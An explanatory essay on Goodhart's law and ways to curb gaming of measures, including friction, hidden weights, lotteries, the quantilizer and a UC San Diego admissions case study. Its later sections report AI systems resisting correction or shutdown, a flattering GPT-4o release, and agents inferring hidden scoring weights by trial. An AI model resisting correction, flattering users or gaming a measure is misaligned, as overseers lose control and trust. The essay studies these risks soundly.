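Sometimes the decline is easy to see. In *Don't over-optimize things*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bob keeps shortening Alice's journey to a hotel until he considers a parachute jump onto its roof. A decline in pupils' learning is harder to notice. Suppose learning falls by half a point a year and an annual survey measures it with a standard error of 1 point. The difference between two surveys then has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the authority would need nearly six years to be reasonably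 sure of the decline. If AI made learning fall ten times as fast, the next survey would probably show it, but pupils would already have lost 5 points.

The survey also has to stay free of consequences for schools, or they will start preparing pupils for it.

### Adding friction

Developers can also reduce overfitting by penalising large parameter values, which discourages extreme models without anyone identifying a particular error. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that extra costs could do the same in society. His examples include a small charge for every email, a tax on how much information companies store about users, and a court fee that rises with the square of the number of lawsuits an organisation starts. If the fee for one lawsuit were $10, which an ordinary litigant would hardly notice, a thousand lawsuits would cost $10 million. But an organisation could split itself into ten companies with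 100 lawsuits each and pay only $1 million.

Adding friction, such as a fee or a test, improves a measure only if it hinders gaming more than honest work. In the earlier hiring example, a tailored application was worth $20 to both an able programmer and a weaker one. If a chatbot wrote it for a few cents and the employer charged $15 to apply, both would still apply. A short supervised test would separate them better, because the weaker programmer would find it harder. A high fee would reduce the number of applications but also keep out able people who were short of money.

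The case for friction is that people can become very efficient at something other than achieving what they really want, such as raising a proxy. More efficiency is always welcome if it means achieving what people really want with fewer resources.

### Randomness and concealment

In a 2006 article, the economist Edward Lazear compared exams with speed traps. Drivers who know where the police are will slow down there and speed elsewhere. If the police hide, drivers may slow down everywhere, but only if the average risk of a fine is high enough to deter them.

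The same reasoning applies to an exam that covers two topics out of ten. Suppose a pupil will put in up to 10 units of effort to learn a topic she knows will be tested. If the school announces the two topics, she learns those and ignores the rest. If it keeps them secret, each topic has a one-in-five chance of appearing, so she will put in at most 2 units per topic. If each topic takes 1 unit to learn, she learns all ten, so secrecy works better for easy material. If each takes 5, she learns none, so the school does better to announce the topics when the material is hard. An AI tutor that made learning easier would strengthen the case for secrecy.

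Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer (2018) modelled agents who know the measures but not how much each will count. For example, a teacher might divide eight hours between reading and mathematics, knowing that her employer will pay $10 an hour for only one of them, without knowing which. If she spends all eight hours on mathematics, she is equally likely to get $80 or nothing. If she splits the time evenly, she is certain to get $40. The average is the same, so a cautious teacher splits her time even if she slightly prefers mathematics.

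In one model, incentive schemes with hidden weights lead agents to balance their effort more than open schemes do, but also expose them to more risk. Agents who don't mind risk have no incentive to balance their effort. The weights can also leak, or an agent can work them out if it can try many versions and see the scores. A program can try far more versions than a person can.

Another approach is to make the selection itself partly random. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that sought-after universities and employers give each candidate a chance of an offer proportional to

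1 / (k + r)

where r is the candidate's rank and k is roughly the number of top candidates. If k is 10, the tenth candidate is only 5 per cent more likely to get an offer than the eleventh. With a strict cut-off at ten, one would get in and the other would not. Candidates would gain less from polishing an application to move up one place, but the university would sometimes turn down better candidates if its ranking was accurate.

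Some research funders have tried lotteries. Since 2013 the Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer Grants by drawing lots among proposals that pass a review. In a 2020 survey by Liu and colleagues, 63 per cent of the 126 applicants who replied accepted a lottery for these grants, and 40 per cent favoured it for other types. Most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications, although saving that time is one of its main attractions. The survey could not show whether the lottery had funded better research. AI would also strain lotteries by making proposals easier to write, because each additional proposal that passes the review gives the applicant another chance of winning. Funders would have to limit the number of proposals per applicant.

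In 2016 Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, proposed the "quantilizer", an AI system that chooses partly at random. It starts from a range of actions that people consider fairly safe, such as those a human might take. It ranks them by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q, instead of always taking the top-ranked one. Any action is then at most 1/q times as likely as if the system had picked at random from the whole range. If one in a million of the actions in that range is disastrous, picking from the top 1 per cent raises the risk to at most one in 10,000.

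That guarantee comes from limiting the optimisation pressure, so it weakens as the pressure grows. If the system picks from the top millionth of actions, all of them may be disastrous. Small risks also add up, so a system that takes 10,000 independent decisions, each with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, has about a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one. The method also depends on finding a safe range of actions.

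### Relying less on measures

Regulators can also give a measure less weight. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, published in 2013, asks universities and funders not to judge individual papers or scientists by journal impact factors. Members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment, founded in 2022, promise to rely mainly on expert judgement and to use numbers only in support. An institution can sign a declaration without its committees changing their behaviour, and there is little evidence so far on whether the reforms have improved research.

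Expert judgement takes more time than counting, and AI is adding to the number of papers. Committees can reduce that burden by reading only a few papers from each candidate. Britain's national research assessment of 2014, for example, asked for no more than four pieces of work per researcher. Under such a limit, a scientist gains nothing from a fortieth minor paper, even if AI makes it easy to write. But relying on judgement gives the experts more power. Italy introduced its citation thresholds partly because it did not trust academic committees to choose fairly.

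### Admission tests at UC San Diego

The University of California's experience shows what an institution can lose by dropping a measure. In 2020 its governing board, the Regents, voted to stop considering two standardised tests, the SAT and the ACT, in admissions, against the advice of a faculty task force. The Regents wanted to encourage applications from good students whom the tests had deterred. UC San Diego's *Senate-Administration Workgroup on Admissions Final Report* (2025) reports that applications from Californians to the whole university rose by 18 per cent between 2020 and 2024. It also reports that the number of first-year students at San Diego with mathematics below high-school level rose nearly thirtyfold between 2020 and 2025. About one student in twelve was below middle-school level.

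The table, from the UCSD Department of Mathematics' *Math Placement Data and Early Math Courses*, shows the share of each entering class that started in remedial mathematics and the share that started in any course below calculus. The last column covers public high schools where more than three-quarters of pupils are poor, learning English or in foster care.

| Entering class | Remedial courses | All courses below calculus | From under-resourced schools |
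|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.8% | 14.4% | 17.3% |
| 2020 | 0.5% | 13.9% | 12.6% |
| 2021 | 2.5% | 20.2% | 11.9% |
| 2022 | 6.0% | 28.3% | 27.3% |
| 2023 | 7.0% | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| 2024 | 12.5% | 21.5% | 24.6% |
| 2025 | 11.8% | 16.5% | 19.9% |

Students' preparation worsened in 2021, the first year without the tests, although the share from under-resourced schools fell slightly. But the pandemic had disrupted teaching since the previous spring, so the figures cannot show how much of the decline was due to the new policy. In 2022 San Diego doubled its intake from under-resourced schools, where pupils had lost more learning during the pandemic. Of the 199 additional students in remedial mathematics that year, 159 came from these schools.

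The mathematics department attributes the 2024 jump mainly to a change in the measure. A third of students in one precalculus course had failed the previous autumn, so the department made the course harder to enter and created a second remedial course. The number of remedial students had already grown twelvefold between 2020 and 2022 under unchanged rules, so the problem was real. But by 2025 the share of students starting below calculus had fallen most of the way back to its 2020 level. The thirtyfold rise therefore exaggerates the overall decline in preparation.

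A comparison with other campuses also suggests that dropping the test scores was only part of the cause. Those campuses all stopped considering the scores too, but reported only two or three times as many students unready for precalculus as in 2019. San Diego had never relied heavily on the scores for admission, even when it required them, and used them more to place admitted students in courses.

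Still, the university lost useful information. The mathematics department had found for more than two decades that the SAT mathematics score was the best single predictor of a student's placement. High-school mathematics grades were a poor substitute, with a correlation with placement of only about 0.25. In 2024 more than a quarter of students in the lowest remedial course had a perfect average in high-school mathematics.

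San Diego tried to fix this by rejecting some applicants to mathematics-heavy subjects because of low mathematics grades. Several hundred people were denied a place for this and related reasons, yet the number of remedial students did not fall in 2025. The San Diego workgroup then proposed a "Math Index", which estimates an applicant's probability of needing remedial mathematics from their grades, courses and high school. Including the school helps correct for generous marking, but a good student can be rated lower because earlier pupils from the same school did badly.

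San Diego could check the index by admitting up to 2 per cent of its students at random instead. Otherwise it would never learn how the applicants it rejected would have done. This is a good use of randomness because it tests a proxy while still using it for most decisions.

The university may bring the tests back. The Regents' chair expects a faculty recommendation by June 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC regents set firm, faster 2027 deadline on whether to bring back* (2026). The student association objected in a letter that diversity has increased since 2020 and graduation rates have not fallen, according to CalMatters' *A new review of the SAT at University of California is coming* (2026). Graduation rates respond slowly, however, since students who entered in 2022 were not due to finish a four-year degree until 2026. In November, researchers told the Regents that Berkeley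 and UCLA had admitted more diverse applicants since dropping the tests but that students were less well prepared, according to Daily Bruin's *UC Regents hear research on standardized testing requirements, diversity* (2026). An opinion piece in Palladium magazine argues that the SAT has also become less demanding, for instance by replacing long literary passages with short excerpts.

### Limits on capability

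Some proposals would restrict what agents can do, whatever measure they pursue. Sohl-Dickstein mentions limits on campaign spending, on the number of people in a lobbying group and on the size of AI models. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that the optimisation of general-purpose AI systems must be limited. They propose either stopping training early, with a safety margin, or restricting the complexity of what a model can represent.

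Maier and colleagues argue that developers cannot state everything they want as a mathematical objective, and that training on limited data does not produce a system that fully satisfies even the stated objective. Whether further optimisation helps or harms depends largely on whether the resulting errors have heavier tails than the goal. Nobody can measure the goal well enough to find out, so nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. They consider harm a plausible default, because the errors can grow in any of the many respects that the objective leaves out.

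This last step is weak because the number of omissions does not determine how heavy the tails are. The sum of many small, independent errors tends towards a bell curve. Heavy tails are more likely if a single loophole can produce an enormous score. A capable system searching for loopholes may well find one like that, but this claim needs evidence.

Nor does ignorance of the turning point tell developers where to stop. Suppose it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10 units of training, and developers cannot tell when they have passed it. Each unit before the turning point adds 1 to the value of the system, and each unit after it subtracts L. The best place to stop is then at

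10 / (1 + L)

units. If L is 1, developers should stop after 5 units, and if L is 9, after 1 unit. The right limit depends on how much harm they would do by going too far.

The value of a cautious limit also depends on whether developers can go back after passing the turning point. OpenAI passed one with its flattering version of GPT-4o, but noticed within days and restored the earlier version. Maier and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable system would resist such correction, because people who restrict or change it would reduce its chances of scoring well. If so, developers could not safely find the turning point by trial and error, and a cautious limit would make sense. Maier and colleagues' case for a limit therefore depends mainly on irreversible loss of control. Some models have resisted being switched off in experiments, though Neth notes that it is unclear how much of this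 was role-play.

A limit on model size could also backfire. In Sohl-Dickstein's curve-fitting example, shrinking the largest model to a medium size would have worsened its predictions. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models allowed more optimisation before quality fell. A rule that shrank the models used for grading could therefore make AI systems less safe.

Greater capacity is a riskier remedy for institutions. Sohl-Dickstein gives the example, which he calls dystopian, of a society that puts cameras in every building and opens every database to the public so that everyone can trust everyone else. Clean energy research, another of his examples, is more attractive because it would reduce the conflict between producing more and polluting less. Extra money for English hospitals may have similarly eased the conflict between new and existing patients.
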